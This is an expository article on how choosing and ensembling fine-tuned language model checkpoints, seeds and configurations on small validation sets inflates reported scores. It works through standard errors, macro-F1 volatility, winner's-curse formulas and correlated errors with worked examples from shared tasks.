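# Selecting and Ensembling Fine-Tuned Language Models on Small Validation Sets: How Scores Become Inflated and What to Do About It

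## What is selected, and how little a few hundred examples can show

Fine-tuning means taking a language model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on a small set of examples from one task. Each example has a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as whether a news sentence asserts a cause or what kind of product a video advertises. For classification tasks like these, engineers usually add one new layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a choice among the labels. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a few passes through the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early and widely used language model from Google. Their version had 340 million weights, with only 2,048 in the new layer.

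Training twice with the same recipe but different random seeds produces two different models. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, and it determines the initial weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. Dodge and colleagues changed only the seeds across 625 runs on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about seven points, partly because some runs failed to learn at all. A single run can also yield several models, because training software can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, giving 10, 11 or 31 per run. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of accuracy.

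A candidate is any checkpoint, seed, training configuration, prompt or combination of models that someone could choose to keep. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) describes competing checkpoints, prompt variants and training recipes as routine products of current model development, so the pool of candidates tends to be large.

To choose among them, a team needs labelled examples that the models have not trained on, so it usually divides the data into three sets. The models learn from the training set. The team compares candidates on the validation set. The test set measures the final system and should play no part in any choice.

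In a shared task, a competition common in language research, the organisers give every team the same data, withhold the test labels and publish the test scores on a ranked list called a leaderboard. They call the validation set the development set, or dev set. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the organisers' side. Teams had to classify sponsored segments in YouTube videos, with 2,353 examples for training, 504 for development and 503 for the test. The development phase lasted three weeks and the evaluation phase one week. There were 21 entries, and the top four scores were within 0.033 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The older RTE dataset has an even smaller validation set, with 277 examples.

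### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of examples a model labels correctly. It has a known weakness when some labels are rare, since a model can ignore a rare label entirely and lose almost nothing. Organisers therefore often rank entries by macro-F1, which gives every label the same weight. For one label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, recall is the share of its true cases that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Written in counts, as in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), it comes to

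F1 = 2 × (correct uses of the label) / (all uses of the label + all true cases of the label)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of these values over the labels.

Macro-F1 is jumpy because it gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. One ChildSafeAds subtask has eight labels, and the label for marketing of unhealthy food applies to just 5 of the 504 development examples. Suppose a system uses that label five times and is right four times. Its F1 on the label is 8/10, or 0.80. If it misses one more of the five cases, that F1 drops to 6/9, or 0.67, and macro-F1 over the eight labels falls by 1.7 points. One more wrong answer in 504 would lower plain accuracy by only 0.2 points.

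A second subtask has five labels, and its rarest, "other", occurs twice in training, never in development and once in the test set. Bertaglia and colleagues report that getting this one test example right or wrong determines about a fifth of the subtask score. They also average only over labels that occur in the true answers or the predictions. If a system never predicts "other", its development score is therefore averaged over four labels and its test score over five, with a zero for "other". If it scored 0.80 on development and did equally well on the remaining four labels in the test set, its test score would be 0.64. Macro-averaging causes similar problems outside language tasks. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that macro-averaged metrics need more examples than pooled ones before their confidence intervals become reliable.

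### The standard error of accuracy

Accuracy is easier to analyse. Suppose a model would label a fraction p of all examples of some kind correctly. That fraction is its true accuracy, which nobody can observe. A team has n examples of that kind, picked independently, and scores each one 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of this sort has mean p and variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n for the accuracy. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

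SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that gets 240 of 300 validation examples right has a measured accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points. Accuracies measured this way roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, a margin of about 4.5 points either way. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably between 75.5% and 84.5%.

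The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes 1,200 examples and getting it down to one point takes about 6,150. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, gives a margin of 2.2 points on 2,000 examples. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) points out that SemEval-2020 Task 1, a shared task on words that change meaning over time, had only 37 target words for English and 31 for Swedish, so a single Swedish word changes accuracy by more than three points.

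*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) concludes from the same formula that 250 examples are enough for reliable results. That seems fair for a rough estimate of one model's accuracy, but it does not carry over to choosing between candidates a point or two apart, since the margin at 250 examples and 80% accuracy is still five points. The bell curve is also a poor approximation on small sets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on it below a few hundred examples. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20 right.

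The formula also assumes that examples are independent, which is often untrue of real validation sets. One set used by Chang and colleagues has 305 mathematics problems, but these are variants of only 244 original questions. The 504 development examples in ChildSafeAds come from 154 channels. A model tends to get related examples right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty for these sets is usually larger than the formula gives.

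Comparing two models on the same examples is somewhat easier, because examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their scores. If two about equally good models differ in correctness on 10% of 300 examples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/300), or 1.8 points, and the margin of error is 3.6 points, so a two-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand examples.

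### A typical entry

Suppose a team has 300 validation examples. It trains 20 versions of a model, varying the seed and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and keeps the version that scores highest on those examples. It then tries ensembles, which average the outputs of the best few versions, and submits one that scores a little higher still. By then the team has scored models on the same 300 examples dozens of times, and it reports the highest score it saw.

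Actual entries look much like this. In the overview of *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), a competition on detecting political stance in Arabic text, most of the described systems are fine-tuned models, and several teams used ensembles. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar (2026), in *Shrome at Touché*, give an unusually candid account of the routine. One subtask was to decide whether a sentence asserts a cause, denies one or does neither, and they had 502 development examples for it. They trained copies of BERT with different seeds and kept the checkpoint of each with the best development macro-F1. Four of the copies scored between 0.877 and 0.890 individually, and averaging them raised the score to 0.903. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.895, so they left that copy out. The four-model ensemble scored 0.817 on the test set.

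The two authors state that they made nearly every design choice on that one development set, with nothing held back to check the result. Selection was probably not the whole cause of the drop, since a harder test set would also lower the score, and we cannot separate the two effects from one entry. Still, the size of the pools suggests that selection played a part. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, had 1,149 configurations to choose from for a single competition.

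### Two separate harms

Choosing the highest score can go wrong in two ways. To illustrate the difference, suppose two teams each train three models and score them on 300 examples.

| Team | Model | True accuracy | Validation score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 80.0 | 79.0 | |
| First | B | 80.0 | 80.3 | |
| First | C | 80.0 | 82.7 | yes |
| Second | D | 82.0 | 80.7 | |
| Second | E | 80.0 | 82.7 | yes |
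| Second | F | 78.0 | 77.3 | |

Both teams report 82.7 for a model whose true accuracy is 80.0, so both overstate it by 2.7 points. Selection optimism is the average of this excess over the many validation sets a team might have had. The first team lost no accuracy by its choice, since its models are equally good. The second passed over model D, which is two points more accurate, and those two points are its selection loss. Neither team can tell from its own validation scores whether its choice lost any accuracy.

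Optimism can therefore occur without loss, but on average loss cannot occur without optimism. This holds if the team fixes its candidates before scoring them and each validation score is right on average. The winning score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's score, because otherwise that candidate would have won. So the average winning score is at least the best candidate's true accuracy. Subtracting the chosen candidate's average true accuracy from the average winning score gives the selection optimism, and subtracting it from the best candidate's true accuracy gives the selection loss, so the optimism is at least as large as the loss.

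Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, make a similar distinction for the search over training settings. They call the gap between validation and true performance meta-overfitting, and note that it is necessary but not sufficient for overtuning. Overtuning is narrower than selection loss because it counts only candidates that were once in the lead. If the second team trained D first, D led until E overtook it, and replacing D with E was overtuning. If the team trained E first, D never led, and choosing E lost the same two points without overtuning. Schneider and colleagues consider the inflated score the lesser problem, arguing that validation scores exist mainly to rank candidates. That is reasonable for a team that only wants the best model, but less so for anyone who uses the development score to predict true performance.

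The first team's position is realistic. Chang and colleagues split their evaluation items in half and used one half to pick the most accurate checkpoint of each run. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Choosing this way did no visible harm, but nearly all of the apparent gain came from scoring the checkpoint on the same items used to choose it.

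Steigerwald and colleagues, the Nürnberg team, divided the 504 development examples into two halves with no channel in common and ranked 300 candidate ensembles on each. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.37 for the three subtasks. Such low correlations matter only if the ensembles differ in quality, and on the first subtask they may have. The one ensemble that the team picked by its development score had the lowest test score of four, 0.534, while the others scored 0.594 to 0.646. That entry also loosened the voting rule for rare labels, which may have contributed to its low score.

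Decision analysts and statisticians knew about both harms well before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Economists had seen inflated winners in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces this "winner's curse" through genetics and clinical trials to today's leaderboards. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed more generally that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased.

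Their illustration, with figures from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), has three options, each estimated with a standard error of one unit. When the options are equally good, no choice can be wrong, but the expected disappointment is 0.85 units. When neighbouring options differ by one unit, the disappointment falls to 0.54, but the best option is chosen only 73% of the time. A wrong choice loses at least one unit, so the average loss is at least 0.27. At a spacing of three units, the best option is chosen 98% of the time, and both the disappointment and the loss nearly vanish. The loss is thus worst when candidates are roughly one standard error apart. For 300 examples at 80% accuracy, that is about two points, the size of difference that fine-tuning teams spend their time on.

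The standard machine learning reference is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error, which is the average error when each part of the data is left out of training in turn. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error, which they could compute because they had generated the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. When they chose the settings on separate validation sets instead, the settings chosen with 256 examples were much closer to the true optimum than those chosen with 64.

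## Calculating how far the best validation score overstates accuracy

Before seeing a test score, the team can use a short calculation to estimate the size of both harms from the number of candidates, the spread of their true accuracies and the amount of luck in each validation score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt it from animal breeding, where the same equation predicts how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

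### The formula

Each candidate's validation score is a sum of four parts:

score = average true accuracy of the pool + true advantage + shared error + individual error

The true advantage is the candidate's accuracy minus the average, so it can be negative. The shared error comes from the examples. If the validation set happens to be easy, every candidate scores too high by about the same amount. The individual error is the remaining error, which arises, for instance, when the set happens to contain a few extra examples of a kind that one candidate gets right. Let s be the standard deviation of the true advantages (the true spread) and e the standard deviation of the individual errors. Suppose that the true advantages and individual errors are normally distributed and independent of each other.

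The shared error shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot change which candidate wins. A candidate's lead over the pool's average score is its true advantage plus its individual error. Variances of independent quantities add, so the leads have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

The winner has the largest lead of K candidates. Call the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution κ. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. There is no simple exact formula for κ, but the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists computed values for up to 200 draws. The winner's expected lead is

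lead = κ × √(s² + e²)

Only part of this lead is real. Imagine a plot of many candidates, with the measured lead on the horizontal axis and the true advantage on the vertical axis. The best straight line through the points has a slope equal to the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the measured lead. The covariance is s², because the individual error has nothing to do with the true advantage. The slope is therefore s²/(s² + e²), and with normal distributions the line gives the average true advantage at every measured lead, including the largest. The team picks the winner by its score alone, so the fact that it won adds no further information. Multiplying the lead by the slope gives the real gain, and the rest is selection optimism:

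real gain = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

optimism = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

When all candidates are equally good, s is zero and the optimism is κ × e. Smith and Winkler's example with three equal options has 0.85 units of disappointment because κ for three draws is 0.85. The formula also gives the selection loss, which is the expected advantage of the truly best of K candidates, κ × s, minus the real gain.

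### Twenty candidates on 300 examples

The team from the previous section has 300 validation examples and 20 candidates with about 80% accuracy. The standard error of each score is 2.31 points, and κ is 1.87.

Suppose first that the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, as if each candidate had its own 300 examples. On average, the best score then exceeds true accuracy by 1.87 × 2.31 = 4.31 points, entirely by chance. The team would see about 253 correct answers from a model that typically gets 240.

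Seeds and learning rates usually make some difference, so now suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point. The leads then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 5.33) = 2.52 points, and the winner's expected lead rises to 4.70 points. Only 1/6.33 of that lead, or 16%, is real, which is 0.74 points. The other 3.96 points are optimism. The truly best of the 20 would be expected to be 1.87 points above average, so the team also loses an expected 1.13 points by choosing the validation winner instead.

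The candidates are in fact scored on the same 300 examples, so they share much of their error. If 70% of the error variance is shared, the individual part falls from 5.33 to 1.60, and the standard deviation of the leads falls to √(1 + 1.60) = 1.61 points. The winner's lead is then 3.01 points, of which 1.16 points (38%) is real.

| 20 candidates, 300 examples | Winner's lead | Real gain | Optimism | Selection loss |
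|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal candidates, independent errors | 4.31 | 0 | 4.31 | 0 |
| True spread of 1 point, independent errors | 4.70 | 0.74 | 3.96 | 1.13 |
| True spread of 1 point, 70% of error variance shared | 3.01 | 1.16 | 1.85 | 0.71 |

Scoring every candidate on the same examples therefore halves the optimism in this case and also leads to a better choice. The shared error remains, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 5.33), or 1.93 points, and it averages out only over the many validation sets the team might have drawn. On an unusually easy set, the winning score could well be two points further above the true accuracy than the formula gives.

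A team can estimate both s and e from results it already has. If two equally accurate candidates differ in correctness on a share q of the n examples, each has an error variance of about q/(2n). In the earlier comparison of two models that differed on 10% of 300 examples, this makes e 1.3 points, almost the same as in the last row of the table. Subtracting e² from the variance of the 20 validation scores gives an estimate of s². The estimate is rough and can be negative, in which case the scores are no evidence that the candidates differ in accuracy. Hu and Tang found that on 16 examples, the real share estimated from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1.

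### More candidates and more examples

For equally good candidates with independent errors and 80% accuracy, the optimism in points is:

| Candidates | 100 examples | 300 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
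| 200 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Optimism grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. Going from 20 to 200 candidates adds only two points at 300 examples. Even for 1,149 configurations, which the Nürnberg team had at ChildSafeAds, κ is only about 3.3. Adding examples reduces optimism more dependably, though halving it takes four times as many. When the candidates really differ, optimism falls faster as examples are added, because the team can begin to tell the candidates apart. With a true spread of 1 point and 70% of the error variance shared, 20 candidates have an optimism of 3.7 points at 100 examples, 1.9 at 300, 1.3 at 500 and 0.7 at 1,000, while the real gain grows from 0.8 to 1.5 points over the same range.

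Statisticians have long used this kind of calculation. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) applies it to statistical models compared by cross-validation. In that setting, the bias was negligible with two models, could grow rapidly with more, and disappeared once the true model was good enough to get the best score consistently.

A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln K), which is much too large for the pools that most teams have. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87, which raises the estimated optimism from 4.3 points to 5.7. The difference shows up in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a study of programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score best. For the best of 9 prompts on 100 questions, the shortcut predicted about 3.8 points of apparent gain from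 noise alone, while the median in an empirical test was 2.6. For the best of 3, it predicted 3.4 against a median of 1.9. The exact values of κ give predictions of 2.7 and 2.0, so the shortcut explains nearly all of the gap, and little of it is left to attribute to the study's warning that related prompts may count as fewer independent candidates.

The same arithmetic roughly explains a larger drop in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The checkpoints with peak scores on 36 questions scored 7 to 11 points lower on 500 questions. At about 50% accuracy, the standard error on 36 questions is 8.3 points, so picking the best of three to seven equally good, independent checkpoints would produce a drop of that size. The 36 questions may also have been somewhat easier than the 500.

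### Ties and coarse steps

Accuracy on a small set can take only a limited number of values. It moves in steps of a third of a percentage point on 300 examples and 2.8 points on 36. With 20 equally good, independent candidates on 300 examples, two or more tie for first place about one time in seven. Ties are more common when candidates share errors, because their scores are then closer together.

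A tie doesn't change the top score, but the choice among tied checkpoints often depends on an incidental detail of the software. Code that keeps the first maximum it finds favours early checkpoints, while code that replaces the old best whenever a new score is at least as high favours late ones. Chang and colleagues avoided this by averaging the results over all checkpoints that tied exactly. A team that has to submit one model can't do that, but it can choose a rule before looking at the scores, such as keeping the latest of the tied checkpoints.

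The assumption of normal errors is also less accurate when scores are coarse, especially near 100%, because scores can't go any higher. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared the normal model's predictions of optimism with the actual optimism in 444 simulated selections. The actual optimism was typically about 0.6 times the prediction when a selection used 16 items in all, and 0.96 times when it used 1,024. On three pools of eight small classifiers, all over 95% accurate, the model predicted optimism of 7.6 to 7.9 points when each classifier had only eight examples of its own, but the actual optimism was 2.1 to 2.4 points. In the worst case, on very small sets, the model overstated the optimism about sixteenfold. At 80% accuracy and 300 examples, the normal approximation is good enough for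 this purpose.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The shared part of the error affects the result enough to be worth measuring. In their main experiment, Viakhirev and colleagues used eight configurations of one language model, which differed in prompting and in how random the outputs were. They scored all eight on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and treated those scores as the true accuracies. They then drew 20,000 small samples of questions and picked the highest-scoring configuration on each.

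When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the accuracy of the best configuration by 3.09 points. When each configuration answered a different eight of the 64 questions, the excess was 18.87 points. Selection optimism is the winning score minus the winner's own accuracy, so it also includes the selection loss, and it was 3.5 points in the first case and 21.4 in the second. Having an eighth of the questions multiplies each configuration's standard error by 2.8. Most of the remaining difference arises because the configurations no longer share the error that comes from answering the same questions. A team should therefore always score its candidates on the same examples, even if that means using fewer of them.

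These candidates were configurations of a single model. For separately fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation between versions of the same base model in which items they answer correctly. For five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.94 on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, but only 0.40 on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. For equally accurate candidates, this correlation is the shared fraction of the error variance. With 20 such candidates and 300 examples, a correlation of 0.94 would produce an optimism of 1.1 points, and a correlation of 0.40 would produce 3.3 points. The 70% shared variance assumed in the worked example lies between these values, but the right figure for a given task could be far from it.

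The correlation also has to be calculated from the score used to rank the models. When Yang and Chen pooled all items from the two tests, the typical correlation was about 0.90, but for an equally weighted average of the two test scores it was 0.46. GSM8K has under a tenth of the items but contributed about 91% of the variance in that average because its score is noisier. Macro-F1 probably behaves similarly, since much of its variance comes from a few rare labels, and models that agree on nearly every example can still disagree on those.

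### The effective number of candidates

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same optimism as the correlated pool. When 70% of the error variance is shared, e is multiplied by √0.3, or 0.55. For 20 equal candidates, 0.55 × 1.87 is 1.02, about the value of κ for four draws, so the effective number is about four. For 100 candidates with the same correlation, it is about seven. For 20 candidates, it is about eight at one of Yang and Chen's two correlations and fewer than two at the other. Yang and Chen address a different question, how large a leaderboard margin has to be before it is convincing, and calculate that 27 correlated variants count as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation.

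*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint, reports much lower numbers. Its candidates are prompts for two small language models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and sorting news by topic. It measures the winner's bias for 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 examples. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of examples. It reached 8.8 points on the subjectivity task with 100 prompts and 100 examples. By two estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. One estimate works backwards from the observed gap between the winner's score and its accuracy, and the other is based on how many separate patterns of right and wrong answers the pool contains.

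The 8.8 points of optimism are hard to reconcile with the effective numbers of prompts. The standard error on 100 examples is at most 5 points, so 3.5 independent and equally good prompts could produce at most about 4.7 points of optimism. Reaching 8.8 would take at least 16. Part of the mismatch may come from the second estimate, because counts based on patterns of answers stay low in any strongly correlated pool. For example, if every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.7, a standard count of this type stays near 2 however many candidates the pool contains, even though the optimism keeps growing. But the first estimate was similar, so this cannot be the whole explanation. It is safer to conclude only that a hundred related prompts are equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent ones, and that the exact number is uncertain.

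The effective number of candidates also depends on how a team produces them. For prompts written by a language model, it was only 2% to 4% of the actual count, compared with 14% to 24% for prompts written by hand or derived by paraphrasing and mutation. This is the opposite of the preprint's hypothesis. The preprint also tests corrections to the winner's score, and the one that treated every prompt as independent did worse than no correction.

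The figure could be higher or lower for fine-tuned checkpoints than for prompts, which all run on the same frozen weights. Two fine-tuning runs with different seeds end in different weights, so on a hard task they may disagree more than prompts do, as Yang and Chen's models did on GSM8K. Checkpoints saved 25 steps apart in one run are probably closer to the prompts, because their weights differ little. The general relationships should carry over, since they follow from the formula. Optimism rises slowly with the number of candidates, falls with the number of examples, and is smaller when candidates make the same mistakes. The range of 1.5 to 3.5 should not carry over, but a team can calculate the figure for its own pool from the disagreement rate.

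### Where the formula fails

The normal distribution describes true accuracies poorly when some runs go badly wrong, as several did in the RTE experiments of Dodge and colleagues. Suppose 16 of 20 candidates are equally good at 80% and four failed to train and reached only 55%. The true spread is 10 points, so by the formula 95% of the winner's lead is real and the optimism is 1.0 point. But the four failures have no chance of winning, and the optimism from choosing among the 16 equal candidates is 4.1 points if their errors are independent. A team should leave out such failures before it estimates the spread.

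Hu and Tang had the same problem with prompts, because an occasional rewrite ruined the model's performance. In nine settings, they compared the predicted share of the winner's lead that was real with the observed share. The formula based on a normal distribution was off by 0.064 on average and tended to overestimate this share when the effects had long tails. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034.

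When candidates are spread more evenly than a normal distribution, the formula instead overestimates the disappointment. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, it would predict 0.60 units of disappointment when neighbouring options are one unit apart, compared with 0.54 in simulation. When they are two units apart, it would predict 0.38, compared with 0.21 in simulation.

Viakhirev and colleagues proved upper bounds on optimism that require only the variances of the errors, whatever the shape of their distribution. For the 20 candidates on 300 examples, the bound is 7.1 points if the errors are independent and 9.8 if they are correlated but never negatively. Optimism in typical pools is well below these figures, so the bounds are useful mainly for checking a claimed gain. For example, a lead of 12 points over the average of such a pool is very unlikely to be due entirely to luck.

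Adaptive search violates the formula's assumption that the team fixed its candidates before scoring any of them. Many teams train a few configurations, look at the scores and try more settings near the best one, so later candidates are based on earlier ones that scored well partly by luck. Yang and Chen exclude this case from their guarantees. Hu and Tang applied the formula to GEPA, a program that improves prompts by adaptive search. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. For another optimizer, which chooses from a fixed set of prompts, the formula in one case predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points when the actual figure was 5.5.

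A team that keeps changes only when the score goes up can be misled by a single change. Suppose a change makes the model worse by one standard error of the measured difference. The measured difference is right on average, but the team keeps the change only when random error more than offsets the harm. When the team keeps such a change, the measured gain overstates the true effect by about 1.53 standard errors on average. For two models that differ on 10% of 300 examples, that is 2.8 points, and the change has made the model 1.8 points worse.

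Reusing the same examples for later decisions causes another problem, because the first winner's score contains luck and every later candidate has to beat it. In the last row of the worked example, that luck is worth 1.85 points. If the team trains the winner further and the new version inherits none of the luck, it has to be 1.85 points better just to tie. In the experiments of *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, this handicap was between 1.07 and 1.75 points. The paper also proves that reuse does not raise the risk of accepting a useless update, but only if the team decided how to train the update before seeing the scores. Hu and Tang suspect that the handicap can also lock in a lucky early winner, though their experiments could not isolate the effect.

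Reusing the validation set also makes it easy to undercount the candidates. A team that trains 20 runs, keeps the best of 10 checkpoints from each and then picks the best run will probably say that it chose from 20 models, but it has scored 200. If their errors were independent, the best score on 300 examples would overstate accuracy by 6.3 points with 200 candidates, compared with 4.3 points with 20. The actual difference is smaller because checkpoints from the same run share many mistakes, but the effective number of candidates in the formula should still account for all 200.

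## Choosing a checkpoint, a random seed or a training configuration

### How often to evaluate during training

Every checkpoint the team scores is another candidate, and a large early experiment showed the effect of scoring more candidates. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. The 625 RTE runs mentioned earlier combined 25 seeds for the initial weights with 25 for the order of the training examples. The best run got 77.3% of the 277 validation examples right, while earlier publications had reported about 70% for the same model and recipe.

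The paper reports no test scores for the four tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the seven-point gain would hold on new examples. The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much could be luck. At 70% accuracy on 277 examples, the standard error is 2.75 points, and the expected maximum of 625 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.1. If all the runs were equally good, the best score would exceed their true accuracy by about 8.5 points with independent errors, or 4.7 points if the runs shared 70% of their error variance. Some of the gain was probably real, since the runs were not all equally good, but luck could account for most of it.

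Dodge and colleagues scored each model ten times per epoch (one pass through the training examples), or 30 times per run. They compared the expected best validation score from this schedule with that from scoring once per epoch or only at the end of training. They recommended scoring more often because it gave higher and less variable results. But the 30 scores include the one at the end of training, so the highest can't be lower than that one, even if all 30 checkpoints are equally accurate. For example, suppose a run's checkpoints are all 80% accurate and share 90% of their error variance on 300 validation examples. The best of three scores then overstates accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and the best of 30 by 1.5.

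Frequent scoring could still be worthwhile if it led to better checkpoints, but in experiments by Chang and colleagues, choosing among checkpoints made little difference to accuracy when there were at least a few hundred validation examples. For each of 60 mathematics runs, they chose the most accurate checkpoint on about 310 validation examples and scored it on a separate test set. On average it was 0.01 points better than the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 further runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, the gain was 0.09 points. With only 32 validation examples, the chosen checkpoint was 0.31 points worse than the last one, although that interval also included zero.

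### Loss or accuracy

Many training programs can select the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is averaged over the examples. The loss on each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92 on that example, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. If both models give another label a higher probability, each answer counts as one error when accuracy is calculated. As training goes on, a model often becomes more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The loss can then start to rise while accuracy is still improving.

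In their original set of 75 runs, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.32. When the validation data grew from 32 to about 310 examples, the gap between the loss-based choice and the last checkpoint narrowed only from 0.75 to 0.70 points, while the accuracy-based choice caught up with the last checkpoint. This suggests that the problem is mostly the loss itself, since random error would have shrunk with more examples. But in 12 runs with a larger set of grade-school mathematics problems, the loss-based choice was only 0.10 points behind the last checkpoint, with a wide interval.

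*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports something similar for small models trained from scratch on one language. Their accuracy peaked after the lowest-loss checkpoint 84% of the time, and the peak was about two points higher than the accuracy at that checkpoint. Part of that gap must be luck, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. For models trained on two languages at once, the gap was 0.6 points.

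Selecting on loss may work better for classification than for text generation. Chang and colleagues used tasks that require the model to write out an answer, but they mention evidence from smaller classifiers that favours selecting on loss. Schneider and colleagues found that searches over training settings lost a smaller share of their improvement to overtuning when they selected on log loss than on accuracy. But they also measured the outcome in log loss, so this doesn't show that selecting on loss produces a more accurate classifier.

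The choice of metric also affects how inflated the score is. If a team selects a checkpoint by its validation loss, the checkpoint's accuracy is less inflated because it did not directly decide the choice. However, the team may pick a worse checkpoint, by about the margin that Chang and colleagues measured. For tasks ranked by accuracy or macro-F1, the last checkpoint is a sensible default, and the loss can help to break ties.

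Chang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no labels. For each validation question, they found the answer that most checkpoints of the run gave, and kept the checkpoint that agreed with these answers most often. This rule did at least as well as selecting on accuracy. It beat the last checkpoint by 0.15 points, but this gain was also within the noise.

### How many seeds and configurations to try

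Results can vary greatly or very little across seeds, depending on whether some runs fail. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which is about the size of the BERT that Dodge and colleagues used, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on a large data set of paired questions to 18.2 points on one version of RTE. (They label these figures variances in their table, but the formula takes a square root.) Mean accuracy was 69.6% on that version and 84.0% on the other, which suggests that some runs failed to learn.

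No seed was best across the tasks. Dodge and colleagues had reported that some seeds are better than others, and that one initialisation was among the best three on all four of their tasks. But their statistical evidence for this is affected by selection, because they picked the best and worst of up to 25 seeds by score and then compared them. The highest and lowest of 25 groups tend to differ even when the groups are equivalent. After correction for the number of possible pairs, only two of their eight comparisons remain significant.

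Because the test labels are not public, Zhou and colleagues used the development set as their test set, so they could not check whether the best seed stayed best on new examples. They found that two seeds gave the same answer on 94.8% of the examples in BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) but only 79.1% in WiC (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). By the formula for disagreement, each seed's individual error on 300 examples would be 0.9 points on BoolQ and 1.9 on WiC. The best score among 20 equally good seeds would then overstate that seed's accuracy by 1.7 and 3.5 points, respectively.

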